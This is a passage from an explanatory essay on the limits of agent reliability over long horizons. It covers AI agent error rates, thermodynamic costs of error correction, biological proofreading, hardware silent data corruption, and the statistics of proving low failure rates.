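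Somewhat stronger models also have trouble with plans. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, mistakes in planning and memory came to dominate. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before finishing the transfer. Voting on each command might not have prevented this, because each command could have correctly carried out a bad plan.

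#### Whether the risk rises during a task

METR's data at first seemed to show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that let the risk change over time and found that it declined for every model. This persuaded the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw his earlier hypothesis that the risk per minute of human working time is constant.

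But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether the risk falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a constant, high risk on some tasks and a constant, low risk on others. Almost all the very long tasks it completes will be low-risk ones. The average risk will then appear to fall with task length, even though the risk on each task stays the same throughout.

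Zhao therefore ran a controlled experiment with chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Each chain had a short version and a long version with the same first steps. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of this decline.

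The risk of an error at each step also rose during the long chains. If it had stayed constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower on average. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore be much too low for the same steps in a longer task. The results come from one kind of arithmetic and two fairly small models, so they do not establish that the risk rises in ordinary work.

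### Task length and the required success rate

An agent can usually meet a higher standard only on shorter tasks. METR (2026) describes the relationship with this formula, where S is the required success rate and β (beta) measures how steeply success falls with task length:

task length at success rate S = task length at 50% × ((1 − S)/S)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it had tested at the time, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 12 hours and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take them a little over 1 hour. If the same curve held at 99%, the tasks would be only 10 to 20 seconds long.

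That last figure is very uncertain. Hamilton found that the curve with a changing risk fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, but Ord points out that it gives a 99% task length only a twentieth as long. METR found that even at lower standards, reasonable changes of method could shorten recent models' 50% lengths by up to 35% and double their 80% lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking 30, so shortening a task within that range may do little to make AI more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

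Models also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. To account for this, one of the alternative curves METR tried caps the success rate at 99.5%, a figure based loosely on research into human reliability. If a model fails one task in 200 however short the task is, it cannot reach a 99.9% success rate on tasks of any length. Dividing the work into smaller pieces then cannot make the agent effectively perfect unless it also checks each piece.

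A higher standard can also be set by requiring repeated success. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that compared the length of task a model had an even chance of completing once with the length it had an even chance of completing four times in a row. The second was about 2.4 times shorter. The reduction is fairly small because a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This consistency is useful on tasks the model can do, but it also means that voting between attempts at a whole task will often repeat the same failure.

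### Recovering from errors

An agent might also repair an error before it does any harm. If the specification concerns only the final result, a repaired mistake does not count as an error. Self-correction then works like any other check. A model that errs on 1% of steps would have to repair all but about one in 100,000 of its errors to have a 90% chance of success over a million steps.

Some researchers think long outputs need far fewer correct steps than this suggests. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that the coherence of long texts depends on a small share of key tokens, and that the error rate on the rest approaches zero as the model gets more context. A text of 100,000 tokens with 50 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, would then be correct about 60% of the time. If the number of key tokens stopped growing, longer texts would be no less reliable. The argument combines results from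 several fields, and nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same task. It also doesn't apply to tasks like the Towers of Hanoi, where every move matters.

Models are not very good at finding their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap*, which surveys 1,547 papers, concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback. This may be because the misunderstanding that caused an error also affects the attempt to find it. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test or an error message, gives the agent information it did not produce itself.

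Starting again from a confirmed result can be more effective. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about its level on the short chains. MAKER also starts afresh after every move, from a position that has won a vote. But if a wrong position won, no later check would detect it.

The error must also be one that the agent can undo. A program can restore a file from a backup, and an agent working on a puzzle can return to an earlier position. But a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover by the time a payments program discovers the mistake at the next step, so the program has to catch that error before it sends the money.

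## What energy, time and matter allow

Every check, vote and backup takes energy, time and matter, and a bounded agent has limited amounts of all three. Guarding against independent random errors takes modest resources, because the amount required grows only with the logarithm of the reliability the agent needs. Basic physics sets part of that amount, so even the best possible machine would need it.

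### Thermal noise

A memory cell stores a bit in one of two stable states, such as two directions of magnetisation, with an energy barrier between them. The cell's atoms are always moving, and occasionally they gather enough energy by chance to carry the cell over the barrier and flip the bit. If the barrier has height E, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is about:

exp(−E/kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (not the number of checks). The product kT is roughly the thermal energy of one particle, about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at 27 °C. Raising the barrier by 2.3 kT makes flips ten times rarer, whether the starting rate is one in 100 or one in 10^20.

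Suppose thermal motion gives each cell a billion opportunities per second to flip, a typical figure for magnetic storage. The table gives the energy barrier each cell needs for a 99% chance that no bit flips. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits.

| What has to survive | Barrier per cell |
|---|---|
| One bit for 10 years | 45 kT |
| A petabyte for 10 years | 82 kT |
| A petabyte for a billion years | 100 kT |

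The last task is about 10^24 times harder than the first, but its barrier is only a little more than twice as high. Even 100 kT is only about the energy of one photon of blue light.

Designers can't raise barriers freely, because a higher barrier also makes stored bits harder to change on purpose. Heat is another problem, since it affects every cell at once. If the memory warms from 27 °C to 100 °C, a barrier that was 100 kT is only about 80 times the new kT, and accidental flips become roughly 300 million times more common.

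### The heat of erasing errors

An agent that corrects an error has to find out which part was wrong, and this leaves a record. Its memory is limited, so it eventually has to erase the record. Under Landauer's principle, as Bennett (2011) states it in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, any operation that destroys information, such as erasing a bit or merging two paths of a computation, must increase entropy (roughly, disorder) somewhere else in the machine or its surroundings. Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives off at least 0.69 kT of heat on average, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings.

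Records of rare errors can cost far less. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, proves a more detailed version of the principle. Suppose an operation takes several distinguishable starting states to the same final state, and wastes an amount of energy w when it begins in a particular one. At a fixed temperature, the waste for all the starting states must satisfy:

sum of exp(−w/kT) ≤ 1

The operation can therefore waste very little in one case if it wastes more in the others. Suppose a check's record reads "error" one time in a million and "no error" otherwise. The best possible eraser wastes 13.8 kT on the rare record and a millionth of a kT on the common one. Its average waste is about 0.000015 kT, or about 47,000 times less than for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So under Landauer's limit, the least energy an agent must waste to clear its error records falls as its errors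 become rarer.

### Norton's objection

Bennett also defends the accepted view that a machine can, in principle, waste as little energy as its designer likes when performing any operation that preserves information. The philosopher of science John Norton disagrees. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013), he argues that at the scale of molecules, random fluctuations prevent such processes from finishing unless they create more entropy than Landauer's limit requires.

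A process that wastes almost no free energy (energy available for work) has only a tiny push forwards. That push can move a large machine steadily, but thermal motion knocks a molecule back and forth, so a nearly balanced molecular process is about as likely to be at its beginning as at its end. Making the end r times likelier than the beginning requires giving up kT × ln(r) of free energy. Norton (2010), in *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, calculates that odds of only 20 to 1 require 3 kT, more than four times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit.

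An agent needs 18.4 kT per step for odds of 100 million to 1. Each further tenfold improvement in the odds needs another 2.3 kT, the same increase needed in a memory cell's barrier. Norton's argument therefore implies that a single reliable step needs more energy, but that extreme reliability doesn't need much more than ordinary reliability.

James Ladyman and Katie Robertson replied in 2014 that Norton had not established the result, though Myrvold reports that they shared a concern about assuming that molecular processes can run with negligible waste. Myrvold's proof allows for fluctuations by using average heat and work. He accepts Norton's point that the limit would have no force if every process wasted far more than it requires, but argues that fluctuations don't stop a process from coming as close to zero waste as anyone wants.

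Much seems to depend on what the calculation includes. Myrvold treats the controls, such as the position of a piston, as set from outside, and leaves out the machinery that moves them. An agent has to power its own controls, so Norton's accounting is the more cautious choice. But a single clock signal can drive millions of parts together, so the energy needed to push them forwards is shared among them. Norton has not conceded, and in *Too Good to be True* (2025) describes even the successful results in this field as "tendentious relabeling of mundane thermodynamics".

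### Kinetic proofreading

Living cells build long molecules out of small ones with very few mistakes, despite thermal noise. An enzyme that makes a protein has to choose the right building block from several similar ones. The right block binds more tightly, and if blocks just attached and detached until they reached a balance, the difference in binding energy would determine the error rate. A difference of 4.6 kT would give about one wrong block for every 100 right ones, but cells make only about one error in 10,000 blocks.

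The physicist John Hopfield explained in 1974 how an enzyme could use the same energy difference twice, and the biologist Jacques Ninio reached the same idea independently. The process, called kinetic proofreading, has these steps:

1. A block binds to the enzyme. Wrong blocks usually detach quickly.
2. If the block stays long enough, the enzyme spends chemical fuel to move into a second state, from which it almost never goes straight back.
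3. The block can detach again from the second state, and a wrong block is again about 100 times more likely to do so.
4. If the block is still there, the enzyme adds it permanently.

If an agent makes errors 1% of the time and a check misses 1% of those errors, the error rate falls to 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. The error rate after k successive checks is p × q^k, where p is the initial error rate and q is the fraction of remaining errors that each check misses. Each additional check in this example would divide the error rate by another 100.

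Without the fuel, blocks could enter through the second state as easily as they left, and the system would settle into the balance set by the binding energy, with one error in 100. Using the fuel makes the second stage a fresh test of the same block.

Proofreading wastes some of that fuel, because right blocks also detach after the enzyme has used fuel to test them. It also takes time, and the full hundredfold improvement requires such a long delay at each stage that most of the right blocks detach too. A shorter delay makes the enzyme faster but less accurate.

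### Copying DNA

Cells copy their DNA with three successive stages of error control. The rates in the table are typical orders of magnitude and vary by species and kind of error.

| Stage | Remaining errors per letter copied |
|---|---|
| The copying enzyme selects a matching letter | about 1 in 100,000 |
| The enzyme cuts off a badly fitting letter it has just added | about 1 in 10 million |
| Repair proteins find and replace remaining mismatches | about 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion |

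At the second stage, a mismatched letter distorts the end of the new strand, so the enzyme slows down. This gives the end of the strand time to slip into another part of the enzyme, which removes the last letter.

The third stage needs information that the mismatch doesn't contain. If an A sits opposite a C, either letter could be the mistake. The bacterium *E. coli* puts chemical marks on its DNA, and a newly copied strand stays unmarked for a few minutes, which lets the repair proteins distinguish it from the old one. They may cut out more than a thousand letters of the new strand to correct a single mismatch, and the cell then fills the gap by copying the old strand again. Once both strands have marks, this kind of repair largely stops. If neither strand has marks, as in mutants that can't make them, the proteins repair either strand at random, and about half of their repairs make the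 error permanent.

The cell uses extra raw material and energy to achieve this accuracy. In laboratory measurements on bacterial enzymes, proofreading removed several percent of the correct letters along with the wrong ones. Some mutants of the virus T4 copy their DNA more accurately than normal because their enzyme removes letters more readily, but it also removes many more correct ones.

Whether a given error rate makes DNA copying effectively perfect depends on the length of the DNA. At one error per 10 billion letters, *E. coli* makes a mistake in only about one of every 2,200 copies of its 4.6-million-letter genome. A human cell copies about 6.4 billion letters each time it divides, so at the same error rate it has a 47% chance of making at least one mistake.

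### Silent errors in processors

Computer hardware makes errors much more often than it would from thermal noise alone. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, produce showers of other particles in the atmosphere, and some of these flip bits in chips. Error-correcting codes catch most such flips in memory. Manufacturing defects and wear now cause more trouble, and can make a processor return a wrong result without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips of the kind cosmic rays cause.

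Most of the recent evidence comes from training large AI models, which can occupy tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. Silent data corruption caused about 1.4% of these failures, or roughly one every eight days. Google has reported one silent error every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at the Chinese company ByteDance, a rate that would also produce about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed, and only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training.

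#### Defects that come and go

Every hardware error incident that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same GPU, after anything from seconds to days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of hardware errors in deep learning assumed transient faults, which strike once and disappear. Lei and colleagues ran one training program 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. The fault lay in matrix multiplication and appeared only when the numbers were within certain ranges.

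Ordinary tests are poor at finding such defects. In a trial on eight faulty machines, the manufacturer's tests found two, while Lei and colleagues' online checks found all eight. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard tests missed more than 60% of them. Only a quarter of the defects showed up before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The errors then usually became more frequent, perhaps because heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. An agent that measured its component error rate, g, when its hardware was new could be badly wrong about it a year later.

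Monitoring a defective GPU can hide the defect. When Zheng and colleagues added software to record a program's intermediate results, two of the defective GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the extra work altered the timing.

Comparing results from different processors is a better check against such defects than repeating a calculation on the same one. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on Meta's use of AMD GPUs, describes a method that gives all the GPUs in a server the same work and removes the server if one GPU disagrees with all the others. This method caught more than twice as much silent corruption as AMD's own tool. It would still miss a flaw in the chip's design, because all the GPUs would share it.

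#### What protection costs

Running every calculation twice would double the computing required, but selective checks add much less. The system at ByteDance slowed training by only 0.86%. It uses quick tests to find suspicious calculations, then repeats those calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle. To save time, it applies some of the tests to only a sample of the work.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the training of small language models to find which calculations most need protection. Some errors greatly disturbed the model's measured performance, but their effects faded as training continued. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to caused little immediate disturbance but the most lasting damage. The researchers therefore repeated only those calculations in full and monitored most of the others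 for unusual values. This kept training close to normal and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

Recovering from failures can take much longer than finding them, but finding them can also be slow. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) traced 37 interruptions in a 32,000-GPU job at Meta to numerical errors or silent corruption on seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns) suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

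With 100,000 GPUs, some part of the system fails every 18 minutes, and restarting everything takes about 10 minutes. If every failure forced a full restart, the machines would do useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by letting healthy groups of GPUs continue while a failed group restarts. If failures rose in proportion to cluster size, a cluster somewhat less than twice as large that relied on full restarts would spend all its time restarting.

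### A petabyte for a billion years

An agent that has to act for a very long time must at least preserve its instructions. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of how much extra storage would keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. The estimate assumes that each stored bit has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping per day, a rate taken from ordinary working memory. It also assumes that the computer keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

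With a single copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping in a billion years. With three copies, data are lost only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. The chance of this is about 3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)² per day, which still leaves about 2 million wrong bits in the petabyte at the end. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day:

chance per bit per day ≈ 10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^-32

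Multiplying by 365 billion days and 8 × 10^15 bits gives a total risk of about one in 10,000, so there is a 99.99% chance that all the data survive.

The daily reset matters as much as the number of copies. If the computer reset the copies only once a year, flips would have 365 times as long to accumulate, the risk would be 365² times as high, and about 13 bits would be wrong at the end.

Earthquakes and human mistakes can destroy a whole machine. The estimate therefore adds five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and restored within a day. Over a billion years, the chance that all five ever fail on the same day is about 0.04%. In total, each bit needs 25 copies.

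The minimum energy that physics requires for all this correction is very small. About 600,000 of the 4 × 10^16 bits at one site flip each day. By Landauer's limit, erasing the record of every flip there over the whole billion years would release about 0.02 joules of heat, enough energy to lift an apple two centimetres. If Norton is right, and every stored bit needs one molecular step each day that uses 50 kT, the total rises to about 840 kilowatt-hours, which is still very little for a billion years. Real machines use vastly more energy, mainly because engineers design them to be fast and cheap to build.

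The calculation's weak points are its assumptions. It treats errors in the vote counting as negligible, and it needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace old machines for a billion years. It also assumes that the five sites fail independently. Any single event that could destroy all five would need a chance below one in 100 billion per year to stay within a 1% budget. A faulty software update sent to every site could easily be more likely than that.

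### Surviving for ever

Over an infinite time, any fixed number of copies will eventually fail together. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, ask how fast the number has to grow to give an agent some chance of surviving for ever. Suppose each copy has an independent chance g of being lost in one period, and the survivors replace lost copies before the next. If there are N(t) copies in period t, all of them are lost in that period with probability g^N(t). The chance of surviving for ever is therefore the product, over all periods, of:

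1 − g^N(t)

As with an agent whose error rate falls from act to act, this product is above zero if the risks g^N(t) add up to a finite total (and none of them is 1). Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth can be enough. Let N(t) be the logarithm of t to some base a. Then:

g^N(t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/g) / ln(a)

The sum of t^(−b) over all periods is finite if b is greater than 1, which requires a to be smaller than 1/g. Rounding N(t) to a whole number doesn't change this. If a is larger than 1/g, the number of copies grows too slowly and the sum is infinite.

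For example, suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in each period, and the agent keeps 3 + 2 × log10(t) copies in period t, rounded up to a whole number. It starts with three copies and adds two more each time its age grows tenfold. The risk of losing every copy in period t is then at most 0.001/t², which adds up to less than 0.17% over all periods. The agent needs only 15 copies after a million periods and 203 after 10^100. If it added only one copy for each tenfold increase in age, the risk would fall roughly in proportion to 1/t, and the agent would be certain to lose every copy eventually.

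The copying itself is not demanding. In each period, the surviving copies have to make up for the share g that was lost and add the occasional extra one. With 10% losses, each survivor needs to leave only about 1.11 copies on average, counting itself. (The formula in the paper has g where it should apparently have 1 − g.)

#### Light speed and cosmic expansion

The matter an agent can reach limits how many copies of itself it can have. Nothing travels faster than light, so the region it can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows at light speed. The number of copies can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time. Survival requires it to grow only as the logarithm of time, which is far slower.

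The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a stricter limit, because it eventually carries distant galaxies out of reach. The number of copies then stops growing, the risk per period stops falling, and the chance of surviving forever becomes zero. This hardly matters in practice, since 200 copies, each with a 10% chance of being lost per period, would last about 10^200 periods on average. Long before then, according to Sandberg and Armstrong, matter may become too unstable to store information.

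The speed of light matters more when copies have to act together. Moving copies further apart protects them from local disasters but delays their votes. A signal from Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, and sending a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun and getting a reply takes more than eight years. Copies that far away can preserve an agent's goals or repair its memory, but they can't check a payment that has to go out today.

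#### Risks that every copy shares

Copies can still protect the agent when they share some risks. If half the copies always fail together and the rest fail independently, the first half counts as a single copy. The agent then needs almost twice as many copies in total, but the number still grows only logarithmically. Even if the agent had to square the number of copies, growth would be slow. But if some risk of losing all the copies at once never shrinks towards zero, the agent has no chance of surviving for ever, however many copies it makes.

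Sandberg and Armstrong think such common causes will dominate in reality. Some come from the backup system, which might fail to notice a lost copy or replace it with a defective one. To guard against this, the agent can run several independent backup systems, with another system to repair those, and so on in a slowly growing tree. Other common causes come from outside and don't depend on the number of copies, so beyond some point more copies would not help.

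### The universe as a horizon

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. In quantum mechanics, the maximum number of distinct steps a system can take per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd calculated this maximum rate for all the energy in the observable universe and multiplied it by the universe's age.

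No agent in our past could have had a horizon longer than 10^120 acts. With an error budget of 1% over a horizon that long, the error rate would have to be 10^-122 per act. An agent that always errs would reach that rate after halving its error rate only about 400 times. An agent with a raw error rate of 1% and checks that each miss 10% of errors would need 120 checks per act. The checks use operations too, so fewer than 10^118 acts would fit within 10^120 operations. A thermal barrier that lets one attempt in 10^122 succeed is 281 kT high, which at room temperature is about three quarters of the energy that holds a nitrogen molecule together.

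Independent noise is therefore a solvable problem over any horizon that physics has allowed so far. Over the same horizon, no known method of checking comes close to controlling errors with a common cause. This agent would exceed its error budget if more than one in 10^120 of its wrong acts slipped past every check for a shared reason.

### How many checks are worth buying

An agent with enough resources for 120 checks may still have better uses for them. If each check costs c and an error causes a loss of L, the expected cost per act is:

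c × k + L × p × q^k

The first term rises by the same amount with each check, while the second falls by a constant factor. One more check is worth buying as long as the loss it prevents is larger than its price. The kth check reduces the chance of an error from p × q^(k−1) to p × q^k, so the agent should buy it if:

L × p × q^(k−1) × (1 − q) > c

Treating k as a continuous number and setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the lowest point:

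k = ln(L × p × ln(1/q) / c) / ln(1/q)

With c = 1, L = 1 billion, p = 1% and q = 10%, this comes to 7.4. The table shows which whole number is best.

| Checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.01 | 9.01 |

The agent should stop at 7 checks, because the eighth would use resources worth 1 to prevent an expected loss of only 0.9. If an error were a thousand times more damaging, three more checks would be worth making. If an error did only 100 in damage, even the first check would be a waste. The value of what a check uses, c, should include any delay and the work of redrafting right acts that the check rejects. For some acts, c is so high that no check is worth making.

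Running the best number of checks doesn't make the agent effectively perfect. Seven checks leave an error rate of one in a billion, which keeps the chance of any error within 1% for 10 million acts. Over a billion acts that chance rises to 63%, and further checks would still not be worth running. Keeping it within 1% over a billion acts takes nine checks, which make sense only if the owner values an error-free record for its own sake or thinks an error would do more damage than L allows for.

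Suppose a common cause lets 1% of wrong acts get past every check, however many there are. The seventh check is still worth adding and the eighth still isn't, but the agent now has an expected loss of about 100,000 per act that more checks of the same kind can't reduce. It would do better to spend even 1,000 per act on a different source of information that catches half of those errors, since this would reduce the expected loss by 50,000.

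## Showing that the error rate has been reached

A claim of effective perfection depends on p, q and the share of errors that escape every check, the same figures an owner needs to decide how many checks to run. Any of these figures may be wrong. Anyone judging the claim first needs to know the specification, the horizon, the error budget and the situations the agent will meet, because a record that supports one claim can be useless for another. The evidence comes from testing the agent, an argument about how it works, or both.

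### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent performs n test acts without an error. If its errors are independent and its error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)^n, or about exp(−n × e) when e is small. This falls to 5% when n × e equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. An agent with an error rate above 3/n would therefore have made an error in more than 95% of such tests. This gives the rule of three:

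error rate < 3/n, with 95% confidence

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean record alone can't show that.

A small test shows little about how rare errors are, even when the system makes none. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rejected all 36 flawed cases in one set of problems and wrongly flagged none of the 36 valid ones. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8% on the rate of each kind of error, and the paper's two-sided intervals reach 10%.

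MAKER's error-free solution of the Towers of Hanoi is a much longer record, of 1,048,575 moves. It shows with 95% confidence that the final error rate was below about one in 350,000 per move. But at that rate, a second attempt at the puzzle would have only a 5% chance of being flawless. Keeping the chance of any error in a million acts to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100 million per act. Showing that rate with the same confidence takes about 300 million acts without an error, which is 300 times the horizon.

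*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how much failure-free operation industrial safety software needs. The first three rows of the table use the paper's figures, and the last row extends them to aviation's limit for each type of catastrophic failure.

| Failure rate to show | Clean record for 95% confidence | Clean record for 99% confidence |
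|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. To meet the 95% standard in the last row, a single flight computer would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure.

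### Butler and Finelli's case against testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. If testers ran one copy of the system, they would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Ten copies would shorten this to 114,155 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

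Testers may not save time by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement, because each remaining fault takes longer to find. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

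The main obstacle to testing is the number of acts. A flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, or about 360,000 in 10 hours. By the same calculation, a system that received one input a month would need only 16 days of testing, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. An agent that makes few decisions is much easier to test than one that acts constantly, as long as somebody can quickly tell whether each decision was right.

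Redundant software doesn't avoid the problem. If three programs vote, the system fails whenever two of them give the same wrong output, so it fails at least as often as any one pair does this. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that each pair gives the same wrong output less often than that, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

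Assuming that programs fail independently would shorten the test but could give a badly wrong answer. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would calculate a failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher. The Knight-Leveson experiment could detect dependence only because its programs failed fairly often.

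Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either lower the standard or give up on showing by experiment that they have met it, and they find neither option very appealing.

### Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian version

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a Bayesian method, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After a clean record, the assessor gives each rate a weight proportional to exp(−rate × clean hours), its chance of producing that record. Averaging the chance of further success over all the rates gives:

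chance of no failure in the next hours = clean hours / (clean hours + next hours)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 99% chance, it must already have run without failing for 99 times as long as the next period. An agent that is allowed a 1% chance of any error over its next million acts would first need 99 million acts without error. That is fewer than the rule of three requires, but still far more than most testers could run.

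A more favourable starting belief can work like extra hours of testing without a failure. If an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, and has tested it for a year, the starting belief has to account for more than 99.999% of the hours, so the year of testing adds very little to the assessor's confidence.

### Prior evidence and more modest claims

Some kinds of prior evidence make testing far more useful. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work by Strigini and Povyakalo that combines a record of no failures with evidence that a program is fault-free. Suppose a proof makes an assessor 97% sure that a program has no faults, but the assessor has no idea how often the program would fail if it had one. The program then passes a million tests.

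If a fault caused frequent failures, the tests would probably have exposed it. If it caused extremely rare ones, the program will probably get through the next million acts as well. The worst case is in between, where a faulty program has an even chance of passing the million tests and an even chance of then failing during the next million acts. The risk is about:

0.03 × ½ × ½ = 0.75%

Updating the 97% on the clean record makes this 0.76%. The program therefore meets a 1% budget after a million tests, rather than 99 million or 300 million. The assessor still has to justify the 97%, which no test of this length could do.

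The other solution is to claim a lower reliability. Sizewell B's complex shutdown system, which had a simpler one as a backup, was allowed to fail on one in 1,000 demands, and 4,600 tests without a failure can show with 99% confidence that it meets this limit.

An owner could also begin with a short horizon and extend it as the agent's record grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent with a million clean acts has about a 99% chance of completing another 10,000 without an error. But the risks accumulate if the owner keeps extending the horizon by 1%. The same agent has only a 10% chance of reaching 10 million acts without an error. Gradual extension makes sense if an early error is tolerable and the owner can learn from it, but it doesn't keep the risk of an error over the whole run within 1%.

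### A century of storage

An archive is a simple agent whose only task is to return the data it received. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010) asks what it would take to show that a system has even a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte undamaged for a century. If bits flip independently at a constant rate, each bit needs a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

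One possible test is to watch a thousand such systems for a year. If they only just met the requirement, about seven of their 8 × 10^18 bits would flip (Rosenthal gives five). The testers would have to compare every bit with its correct value, with less than one chance in 10^19 of a mistake per comparison. The test equipment would need to be far more reliable than the archive, and someone would have to demonstrate that reliability too.

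Manufacturers therefore calculate reliability from models. Rosenthal cites one storage system advertised to run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing any data. This average could be true even if 30% of the systems lost data in their first year, provided the rest lasted long enough to make up for it. The models typically assume that failures are independent and that the software has no bugs, but studies of real systems contradict both assumptions. They also leave out operators' mistakes, which reportedly caused three quarters of data losses over 20 years at the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

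Moving the data to new machines every five years doesn't make the requirement easier to meet. The same number of bits must survive for the same number of years, and the copying can introduce errors. Rosenthal concludes that no feasible experiment could confirm in time that an archive was good enough. The previous section's estimate that 25 copies could preserve a petabyte for a billion years can't be confirmed by experiment either, so our confidence in it depends on its assumptions.

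### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars. With human drivers, the American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate was similar to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

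Ten years later, Waymo had almost reached the first figure. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June, and that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so this record contains enough injuries for a useful comparison.

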